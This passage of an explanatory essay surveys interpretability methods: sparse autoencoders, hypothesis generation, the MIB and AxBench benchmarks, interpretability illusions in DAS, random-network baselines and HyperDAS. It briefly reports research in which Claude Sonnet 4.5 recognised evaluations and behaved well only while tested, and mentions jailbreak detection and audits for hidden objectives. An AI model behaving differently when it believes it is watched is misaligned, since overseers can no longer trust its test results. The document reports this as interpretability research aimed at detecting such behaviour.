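Precision is how often the feature activates when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature activates. Suppose the average outcome is 0.65 for texts that activate a feature and 0.45 for the rest, a separation of 0.20, and that 90% of texts neither activate the feature nor fit the description. With precision and recall of 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, so the description must have a separation of at least 0.14. With precision and recall of 0.80, the right-hand side rises to 0.22, which is more than 0.20, so the description is no longer guaranteed any separation. A feature can therefore predict the outcome well and still produce a worthless hypothesis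 if the language model describes it loosely.

Movva and colleagues tried the method on three real collections of text: pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to randomly chosen readers, Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07 with the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per collection. A hypothesis counted only if it helped predict the outcome on texts set aside for testing, after a regression controlled for the other 19.

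| Method | Where its hypotheses come from | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Descriptions of predictive SAE features | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | Descriptions of neurons in a network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model's guesses from labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

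This count favors varied hypotheses, since two versions of the same idea are rarely both significant in the regression. HypoGeniC predicted the star ratings slightly better overall, but partly with hypotheses like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs produced hypotheses about food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices.

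Some of its findings were also new. Economists had earlier compiled 300 short phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about the speeches, of which 33 were significant, and 28 of those still helped distinguish the parties' speeches after the researchers controlled for the phrases. Generating the standard 20 hypotheses about the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with 15 hours and about $70 for NLParam.

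This is good evidence that an SAE can supply ideas people had missed. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because the SAE described headlines and speeches, and predicting clicks doesn't show what any model computes. The method also relied on people more than the word "unsupervised" suggests. They chose the texts and the outcome, the regression used that outcome to pick about 20 features from a thousand, and some texts were used only to choose the SAE's settings. But they did not have to think of food poisoning themselves, whereas causal abstraction requires people to propose the hypothesis.

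### What the design takes for granted

An SAE starts without a hypothesis about the task, but its design contains several about how networks store information.

An SAE assumes that each concept has its own direction. The network that adds hours on a clock by treating them as angles might store each hour as a point on a circle of radius 1, with the hour at 30 degrees at (0.87, 0.5). An SAE could rebuild all twelve points from four directions (right, up, left and down), but the activations for this hour would then total 1.37. With a separate direction for every hour, they would total 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours twelve directions, and the dictionary would list twelve hours that look unrelated. A researcher would notice the circle only by comparing the directions. DAS also assumes linearity, but it can swap the whole plane that contains the circle at once.

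The sparsity penalty can also distort the feature for a concept that has its own direction. Suppose the network represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1), so that a text about lions produces (1, 1). Separate features for animal and lion would reconstruct this state with activations totalling 2, while a single diagonal feature would need an activation of only 1.41. Training therefore tends to build "animal" into the lion feature, and the animal feature then activates for dogs and horses but not for lions. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Smith and colleagues list it among the main flaws of SAEs. Someone who relied on the animal feature to find every text about animals would unknowingly miss the ones about lions.

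Making a representation sparse also loses information. In their work on harmful prompts, Smith and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the SAE's reconstructions with classifiers trained on the original hidden states. On prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training), the classifiers trained on reconstructions did significantly worse. The SAE had apparently discarded information in the hidden states that was relevant to whether the user meant harm.

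Dictionary size is another limit, because researchers fix the number of features before training, while the number of possible concepts has no obvious bound. Potts argues that SAEs have not been shown to reliably find the most general or most important concepts in a model. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, the model may lack it, or the SAE may have failed to learn it. Researchers using SAEs can find out which only by changing the settings and training again. Potts estimates that repeating the training of Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, would cost more than $200,000 in computing alone. The headline study avoided this expense because it needed only a small dictionary for one collection of texts, which would not be enough for exploring a large language model.

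What the SAE learns also depends on its training text. Smith and colleagues suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs had missed concepts specific to chat, because their training text included no conversations in which the model gave the replies. Further training on such conversations improved the SAEs, but closed only about half the gap to ordinary classifiers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the reconstruction loss probably favours frequent topics over the rare ones a researcher may hope to discover, since a rarely active feature does little to reduce the total error.

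The labels add the assumptions of the language model that writes them. Earlier research on BERT, which Jørgensen and Hansen cite, found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the texts used to interpret it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic labels for SAE features also tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract patterns. A feature might therefore represent an unexpected concept but be labeled with a familiar word.

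Potts adds that researchers also introduce supervision themselves, because they have some idea of which features a good SAE should find. If those features don't appear, they adjust the settings or the training text and try again, gradually moving towards the result they expected. Tuning an SAE only on its reconstruction error and sparsity could guard against this, since neither measure involves concepts. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers behind the 113-task comparison, warns that a lower reconstruction error may not make an SAE more useful.

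### Two dictionaries with the same score

Even perfect training would not settle which dictionary an SAE learns, because very different dictionaries can have the same loss. Potts gives the example of a concept that an SAE may store in one feature or split across two. Suppose a hidden state contains 6 units of a direction for bridges. One feature with an activation of 6 can reconstruct it, and so can two features that both point in that direction, with activations of 2 and 4. Both versions give the same reconstruction and add 6 to the sparsity penalty.

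Limiting the number of active features in an SAE would favor the single feature here, but it wouldn't rule out a different split. If the hidden state also distinguishes travel writing from engineering reports, one feature could fire at 6 for bridges in travel writing and another at 6 for bridges in engineering reports. Any given text then activates only one of them, so the reconstruction, the sum of activations and the number of active features all match those of a dictionary with a single bridge feature. The loss is therefore the same for both dictionaries, and chance differences in training may decide which one appears.

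To someone looking for variables, one dictionary would suggest that the network has a general concept of a bridge, and the other that it represents bridges in travel and in engineering separately. A sparse dictionary has a unique solution under certain mathematical conditions, but Potts considers them unlikely to hold in real networks. The problem also occurs in practice. Jørgensen and Hansen caution that SAE features may not be a complete list, and cite Paulo and Belrose's 2026 conference paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

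Researchers who work with SAEs have largely conceded this point. Smith and colleagues had hoped that SAEs would recover the true set of concepts inside a model, but they now say that current SAEs are far from doing so and that it is unclear whether a true set exists. They argue that an approximate description can still help someone debug a strange failure or understand what deception looks like inside a model. They also mention the Matryoshka SAE, a newer design that trains nested dictionaries of several sizes and seems to reduce feature absorption substantially.

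Peng and colleagues reply that discovery can tolerate unreliable features because researchers check the results afterwards. For example, researchers can count clicks to test the hypothesis that shocking headlines attract them, or intervene on a model to test whether it plans its rhymes. Such checks deal well with false leads. They also make non-uniqueness less troubling, since two different dictionaries may both lead to true hypotheses. But they don't help with concepts missing from the dictionary, because researchers never get a hypothesis to check. These omissions hardly matter to a social scientist who wants a few new ideas about headlines, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to conclude that a model contains nothing dangerous.

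### Comparisons on concepts chosen in advance

Developers of causal abstraction helped create the two benchmarks that most damaged the reputation of SAEs. Geiger is a lead author of the first, and Geiger and Potts are both authors of the second.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares how well different methods locate the variables of a given high-level model. In one task, a language model answers multiple-choice questions, such as what colour a brown box is. The high-level model first computes the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. In another task, the language model adds two-digit numbers, and the high-level model has a variable for the carried one.

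DAS learned a subspace for each variable as usual. For individual neurons (single numbers in the hidden state) and SAE features, the researchers used counterfactual labels to learn which ones to swap. All three methods therefore used the high-level model, but only DAS could adjust the directions it swapped. The table gives the IIA in percent, averaged over the model's layers.

| Variable | Language model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features |
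|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 |
| Position of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 66 | 58 |
| Letter of the answer | Gemma 2 2B | 95 | 84 | 73 |
| Letter of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 86 | 80 |
| Carried one | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 |

Mueller and colleagues say the success of DAS is unsurprising, given its extra supervision. The comparison with neurons is more damaging to SAEs, because their features are supposed to be better units than the raw numbers in a hidden state, and here they were worse. As with the failed hypotheses about Alpaca, the low scores for the carry-the-one variable may mean that Llama lacks the variable or stores it in a non-linear form.

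AxBench tested detection and steering with 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the existing labels of the Gemma Scope features, which should have favoured the SAEs. For each concept, a language model wrote some texts that contained it and others, answering the same kinds of instruction, that did not. Wu and colleagues scored detection by the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. One of the simplest supervised methods, taking the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups of texts, scored 0.94, compared with 0.70 for the SAE feature with the matching label.

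When they ignored the labels and used the training texts to choose the best feature for each concept, the SAE score rose to 0.92. So in many cases the dictionary contained a feature that could detect the concept, but the label pointed to a different one. But counting words scored 0.91, so many of these concepts were easy to spot from vocabulary alone.

For steering, another language model gave each output a combined score from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. Prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA (which fine-tunes a model through a small set of added weights) 0.62, the difference of averages 0.24 and the labelled SAE features 0.17. Choosing features with the training texts did not help this time. Wu and colleagues blame the SAE features' poor results at least partly on the automatic labels. They acknowledge that their supervised methods require a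 concept chosen beforehand, and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen followed up on the labels using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the SAE feature whose activity best predicted it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, screened features for their likely effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features produced scores close to the LoRA results from AxBench, though still below prompting.

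The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts and the new SAE scores come from popular topics that the SAE was already known to represent well. Prompting also scored higher on these simpler topics. Still, the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears, so bad labels are a likely cause of the earlier failure. Jørgensen and Hansen thus blame the automatic labels rather than the features. Their solution was to have people supply the names, but a person exploring an unfamiliar model has no list of tags to match against.

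### How one could measure discovery

These comparisons don't settle whether SAEs are good at discovery, because each one specifies the concept in advance. AxBench gives a method the concept "baseball", and the method has to find or use it. A discovery method would have to list baseball without being asked, and the list would have to be short enough, and the label clear enough, for someone to notice. A supervised classifier scores 0.94 on the benchmark but can't do this, since it produces no list. An SAE could come last on the benchmark and still be the only method tested that helps with discovery.

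An SAE's failure to capture a known concept is some evidence about what it can discover. Harmful intent matters to anyone auditing a model, and a simple classifier can detect it in the hidden states almost perfectly. Yet Smith and colleagues found no single SAE feature that could do the same, and they needed about 20 features to fit even their training examples. Someone browsing the SAE's features would probably not have concluded that the model recognises harmful requests. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no unified concept of harmful intent and the classifier may have built one from many smaller pieces, in which case the lack of a single feature would not be a failure of the SAE.

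A fairer test checks a method's output against a known answer that the method wasn't given. Movva and colleagues built one from Wikipedia articles that people had sorted into detailed topics. They labeled all articles in the five most common topics as positive, then used each method to find what the positive articles had in common. HypotheSAEs recovered two of the five topics exactly. Its hypotheses for the other three were slightly off, such as New York State highways when the topic was roads in the whole Northeast. BERTopic missed one topic entirely, while NLParam and HypoGeniC produced several hypotheses unrelated to any of the five.

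Tests like this still favor SAEs, because SAEs learn frequent topics best. A harder test would be to hide something rare inside a language model and ask people to find it, as some alignment audits have done with hidden objectives.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

By March 2025, the evidence had led Smith and colleagues to make SAE research a lower priority. Their own experiment was designed to give SAEs a fair chance. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on nearly 4,000 others, which used different jailbreaks and different kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to rewrite a harmful-looking text in capitals. They expected a classifier built from a few meaningful SAE features to cope better with the change than an ordinary classifier, which could use every number in the hidden state. But the ordinary classifier was almost perfect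 on the new prompts, and the one built from about 20 SAE features was distinctly worse.

They called this result disheartening but said that it would not have changed their plans by itself. They changed their plans because other groups had found similar results and clear successes were lacking. They reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple alternatives. They concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but still recommended them for exploring mysterious failures and mentioned hypothesis generation as a promising use.

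In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this judgement from SAEs to the broader aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail. Nanda, who leads the team, made the same case the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

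*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents SAEs as a cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, but the post admits that nobody knew what a smaller error implied about what an SAE could do. The team learned far more from work on proxy tasks.

The post's leading example of success starts from a concept that researchers could name. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the usual tests, apparently because the model had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the hidden states, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They already suspected that the model could tell it was being tested, so they did not need a dictionary to come up with the idea.

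Proxy tasks could therefore favour known concepts in the same way as the benchmarks, since an objective test usually needs a known answer. The team partly allows for this by accepting curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers limit their exploration time and then check what they find against a proxy task. The headline study fits that description well, because it used an SAE to generate ideas and fresh data to select which ones to keep. The post also still lists discovering unexpected things as a use of SAEs.

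In 2026, few researchers on either side still present SAEs as a general solution. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend them, write that they are not the cure-all people once imagined. Potts, a persistent critic, thinks the field abandoned SAEs as hastily as it had adopted them, and compares the reaction to giving up on carpentry after learning that a jigsaw is only good for cutting curves. In 2025, Anthropic moved towards transcoders and related designs, which still use a large sparse dictionary and so keep most of the assumptions above. Other groups still train SAEs with millions of features and are looking for better ways to label those features.

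## Why a successful intervention may still mislead

Causal abstraction can miss an algorithm that nobody proposes, and it can also confirm an algorithm that the network does not run. DAS searches an enormous range of subspaces for one where a swap has the predicted effect, and a flexible enough search might find one for almost any hypothesis. This risk matters more with automation, because a program that proposes hundreds of high-level models is useful only if the tests reject the wrong ones.

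### A swap that works through an inactive pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then multiplies the three numbers by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results to get the output. The third number carries the input to the output. The first also contains the input but is disconnected, meaning it cannot affect the output. The second is dormant. It could change the output, but it is 0 for every input.

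Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as one would expect. But a researcher could also swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out the third number:

- The coordinate along this direction is 0.71 on the base and 3.54 on the source, a difference of 2.83.
- Moving 2.83 along the direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the base.
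- The edited state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 * 2 + 1 * 1 = 5.

The output is again 5, and this swap succeeds for every pair of inputs. It works because the disconnected number differs between base and source, and the dormant number can change the output. Only the joint swap links them, and swapping either one alone leaves the output at 1. A researcher who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the network passes its input along this direction.

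Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. In their sentences, two people such as Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8, a block that processes each token separately, plays almost no part in this. DAS still found a direction inside that block. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name (in log-odds) each swap removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

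| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Without its disconnected part, the direction in the MLP block lost most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common in MLP blocks. This block contains 3,072 numbers but outputs only 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected.

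### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger, Potts and colleagues (2024) defend a method they helped create. They object that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the right direction is (0, 0, 1), which picks out the third number. It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the remainder alone, the swap raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count the right direction as an illusion.

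The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output to 5, and both the right direction and the misleading one then pass. Either way, the test gives the same result for both directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, where rotating the hidden state can exchange the roles of the directions. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix numbers from separate components of the model.

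Wu and colleagues also doubt the experimental evidence. GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right, so they would treat a swap that changes 4% of the answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure log-odds because several components may contribute to one signal, and three components with this much influence could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues object that the log-odds can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of the log-odds would reduce that to about 6 to 1, a substantial change.

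Their criticism of another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues looked for illusions in the model's recall of facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but they trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may not work for other facts.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Both find that the position of the names is readable from the residual stream after layer 8 and hardly at all from the MLP block. Geiger also co-authored the version of the original paper published in 2024. They still disagree about whether a pathway that no ordinary input activates is part of how the network works. Wu and colleagues regard it as a real fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components stores the same variable in two parts that cancel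 out. Explaining how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" requires identifying the pathway it normally uses, though this may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

### When the mapping does the computing

A related problem arises if the arithmetic network multiplies each number in the bracket by the number outside and then adds the products, without ever adding the numbers in the bracket. On 2 * (3 + 5), the hidden state h contains (3, 5), and on 3 * (2 + 1) it contains (2, 1). A researcher who believes that h stores the inner sum runs DAS, which finds the direction (0.71, 0.71). Swapping in the second input's value along this direction changes (3, 5) to (0.5, 2.5), whose sum is 3, and the network outputs 2 * 0.5 + 2 * 2.5 = 6. That is the counterfactual label, and the swap would succeed for every other pair of inputs. The IIA is 1.00 because the mapping does the addition, even though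 the network never computes the inner sum. The researcher could discover this by swapping only the 3 for a 2, which would show that the later layers still use the two numbers separately.

A linear mapping can add, but it cannot do much else. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the mapping can be any invertible function, which the definition of causal abstraction permits. They prove that some mapping then gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm under five conditions:

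- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, these conditions let the mapping recover the whole input from a hidden state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select a hidden state that produces that output. Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are reasonable for real models, though they note that the second and third can fail. They prove only that such a mapping exists, and training might never find it.

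Their experiments suggest that training often does. When they repeated the 2023 DAS experiment on pairs of objects with a non-linear mapping, the scores no longer dropped in the third layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex mapping still reached an IIA above 0.80. They also tested Pythia, a family of small open language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. A non-linear mapping scored almost perfectly on untrained models, which cannot do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. But flexible searches do not confirm every algorithm in practice. One of the algorithms for the object task stayed near 0.50 even with the non-linear mapping, apparently because the mapping was not complex enough.

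Restricting the mapping to linear functions prevents the worst cases of this problem, but requires assuming that the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways. A researcher who allows only linear mappings may therefore miss a real variable, but allowing any mapping risks finding one that isn't there. Researchers have not agreed on how complex a mapping may be. They never settled the same dispute over probes, where a powerful enough classifier can learn a concept itself instead of finding it in the hidden state.

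### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even without a flexible mapping, more than one algorithm can pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this, including one that checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, and another that checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network was small enough for the researchers to try every group of neurons.

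One study tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm. It also started from the network instead of a hypothesis, and found 85 parts that compute XOR on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Starting from the network, as SAE users do, did not avoid the problem of many explanations fitting the same network. In larger experiments, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

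These counts depend partly on how an explanation is defined. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network might keep two copies of a variable. Their networks are also tiny and have only a few possible inputs, which leaves little to tell the candidates apart. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. A language model handles far more tasks, so the problem may be milder there, but they argue that anyone who believes this needs to demonstrate it.

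More varied interventions can rule out some competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every ordinary output, and so does one that mentions only B. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the B-only explanation fails to predict. Setting B to 1 refutes the A-only explanation in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both units. The researcher knows which interventions to try in this example, but would have to find them in a large network. A high IIA for one algorithm also does not rule out a high IIA for another.

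### Untrained networks as a baseline

That paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. An untrained neural network can serve as a similar test for interpretability methods, because it has learned no algorithm for them to find.

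The paper recommends running the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of random copies and K is the number that score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + K)/(B + 1).

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. In one experiment, probes used BERT's hidden states to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. The words of the review may already contain much of the information a probe needs, and random layers do not destroy it.

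The non-linear mappings of Sutter and colleagues would fail this test because they score almost perfectly on untrained models too. But passing it shows only that the score depends on something the network learned. Two rival algorithms could both score higher on the trained network than on random ones, and so could the direction that adds 3 and 5 in place of the network.

SAEs face the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They tested automatic labels for 100 features from each SAE. The labels often predicted where the features fire about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The labels did hardly better than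 chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the labels' accuracy seems to reflect regularities in the text that even a random network preserves.

In random networks, a feature tended to fire on one token or a few, while in trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The study shows that a dictionary full of clear labels is weak evidence that the features play a part in what the model has learned to compute, but given this difference, it does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The weakness of this evidence adds to the earlier problem that different dictionaries can fit the same hidden states equally well.

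### Hidden states outside their natural range

In the copying network, every real input gives a state of the form (x, 0, x), so the edited state (3, 2, 1) could never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such departures are common. Its co-authors include Potts, a developer of the method. The paper reports edited states outside the natural range with Boundless DAS, SAE reconstructions, and a simpler method that adds the average difference between two classes.

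Some departures are harmless. Swapping only the third number in the copying network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. But only the first number is mismatched, and it has no effect, so the conclusion that the third number carries the input still holds. The state (3, 2, 1) is misleading because it activates a number that is otherwise always 0.

An edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an edit produces the intended answer while a separate context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the edited network gives a third, unrelated answer. Without the edit, the network doesn't give that answer until the context value reaches 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this effect.

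To reduce these risks, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises the distance between the edited state and a typical natural one. They compute the typical state by averaging the hidden states from inputs where the high-level variables already have the intended values. When they repeated the Alpaca price experiment with a small penalty, the edited states moved closer to natural ones and the IIA did not fall. On an artificial task, mappings trained with a version of this penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. But Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. Researchers also still have to propose a high-level model, because the penalty uses it to choose the natural states.

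### How repeated attempts produce false passes

The more places and hypotheses researchers try, the more likely it is that a wrong hypothesis will pass by luck. Suppose a wrong hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing at any one place. If researchers try it at seven layers and ten tokens, they run 70 tests, and the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^70, or about 97%, assuming the tests are independent. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the true chance is probably lower. With four wrong hypotheses there are 280 tests, and on average 14 of them pass, whether or not the tests are independent.

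A held-out test uses inputs that played no part in the search. If the researchers take only the best of the 280 results and test it once on new inputs, a wrong hypothesis again has a 5% chance of passing. If they retest all 14 instead, the chance that at least one passes again is about 50%. They could also demand a stricter p-value, 0.05/280 or about 0.00018, but the formula above would require at least about 5,600 random networks to reach it. Repeating the entire search on each random network and comparing the best scores takes much less computation. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, provided that none of them matches the trained network's best score.

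The new inputs must also differ from the training inputs in a way that can expose a failure. The non-linear mappings of Sutter and colleagues worked on new sentences, even in untrained models, but failed when the sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary held-out set with familiar names would not have revealed this failure. The Alpaca researchers ran a stronger test by changing the prices, and their mapping passed.

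Held-out tests detect luck and memorisation, but not a mapping that is wrong in the same way on every input. The misleading direction in the copying network works for all numbers, and the direction that adds 3 and 5 works for all sums. To find these errors, researchers have to examine which pathways the network uses on ordinary inputs, or make a different intervention for which the rival explanations predict different outputs.

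## Learning where to intervene and asking less of the researcher

Researchers using Boundless DAS still had to choose the task, the input pairs, the variable, the algorithm and the place to edit. Two newer methods reduce these choices. HyperDAS learns which tokens to edit, and Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI) replaces the high-level model with a list of possible answers and a rule for transferring them. Since the objection to causal abstraction is mostly about the variable and the algorithm, it matters whether these methods reduce how much researchers have to come up with themselves or only how much they have to test.

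### Separating the attributes of a city

After reading the word "Paris", a language model can name the city's country, continent or language, so the hidden state at that word probably contains all three. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for finding the part of a hidden state that controls one attribute without affecting the others. It covers 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The high-level model is a lookup that has a variable for each attribute and outputs the one requested in the prompt.

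Suppose a researcher wants to test a subspace for the continent of a city, using a source prompt that mentions Tokyo. The benchmark has three scores:

- Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. After the swap, "Paris is in the continent of" should lead to "Asia".
- Iso is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes as they were. "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French".
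- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

A Disentangle score of 50% is poor, because a method that never changes anything scores about that much, with a Cause of about 0% and an Iso of about 100%. By contrast, swapping the entire hidden state changes every attribute at once, and it scored about 40% on Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta.

Ordinary DAS trains a subspace only for Cause. Huang and colleagues found that subspaces trained this way for any attribute of a city also changed its continent and time zone. Their multi-task DAS adds Iso to the training. If L_Cause is the error on prompts about the target attribute, L_Iso(j) the error on prompts about another attribute j, and m the number of other attributes, the loss is

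L = L_Cause + (1/m) Σⱼ L_Iso(j).

On Llama 2, the change raised the Disentangle score from 56.5% to 60.1% on entities left out of training, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on prompts left out of training. SAE features scored 48.6% and 46.8%, slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. Even multi-task DAS could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The other supervised methods struggled with the same pairs, which suggests that the model does not store them separately.

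Huang and colleagues looked at every layer but only at the last token of each entity's name, where models tend to gather information about the entity. They called this a simplification and expected better methods to consider other tokens.

### How HyperDAS selects tokens and directions

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) took up that suggestion in *HyperDAS*. Geiger and Potts, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both papers. The new method uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the settings for an operation on another network. Here the other network is Llama 3 8B, whose weights stay frozen.

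In the paper's main example, the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris". The researcher also supplies a description of the concept, "The country of a city". If the intervention works, Llama continues the base with "France".

The hypernetwork first encodes the description as a single vector e, which represents the concept in the context of the base and source sentences. The hypernetwork is a transformer with eight blocks, each of which can also attend to Llama's hidden states from every layer of the base and source runs. Removing this access lowered the Disentangle score for cities from 82.4% to 76.1%.

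HyperDAS then pairs tokens. For every combination of a base token and a source token, it computes a weight from e and the two hidden states. Each base token also has a weight for no edit, and the weights for one base token add up to 1. They determine the state that will replace part of the base token's own state b:

s̃ = w₀b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

where w₀ is the weight for no edit and s₁, s₂ and so on are the hidden states of the source tokens. In the example, the last piece of "Vienna", the token "nna", puts all its weight on "Paris", so s̃ is the hidden state of "Paris". The other base tokens put all their weight on no edit. For them s̃ equals b, and the intervention has no effect.

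The next step is to find a subspace for the concept. Ordinary DAS learns a separate matrix R for each variable. HyperDAS learns one matrix R′ and adapts it to each concept by a reflection. A small network turns e into a vector v, and the adapted matrix is

R = R′H, with H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv).

H is a Householder transformation, which reflects vectors in a mirror at right angles to v. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the rows of R are still unit vectors at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, let R′ be [1 0]. If the hypernetwork produces v = (0.4, −0.8) for the country, R becomes [0.6 0.8]. If it produces v = (1, −1) for the language, R becomes [0 1].

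Finally, HyperDAS applies the usual DAS edit, b + Rᵀ(Rs̃ − Rb), and Llama finishes its run. Training adjusts the hypernetwork and R′ to bring Llama's output closer to the counterfactual label. That label is "France" when the description names the country. When it names the latitude, the label stays "Austria", as in multi-task DAS.

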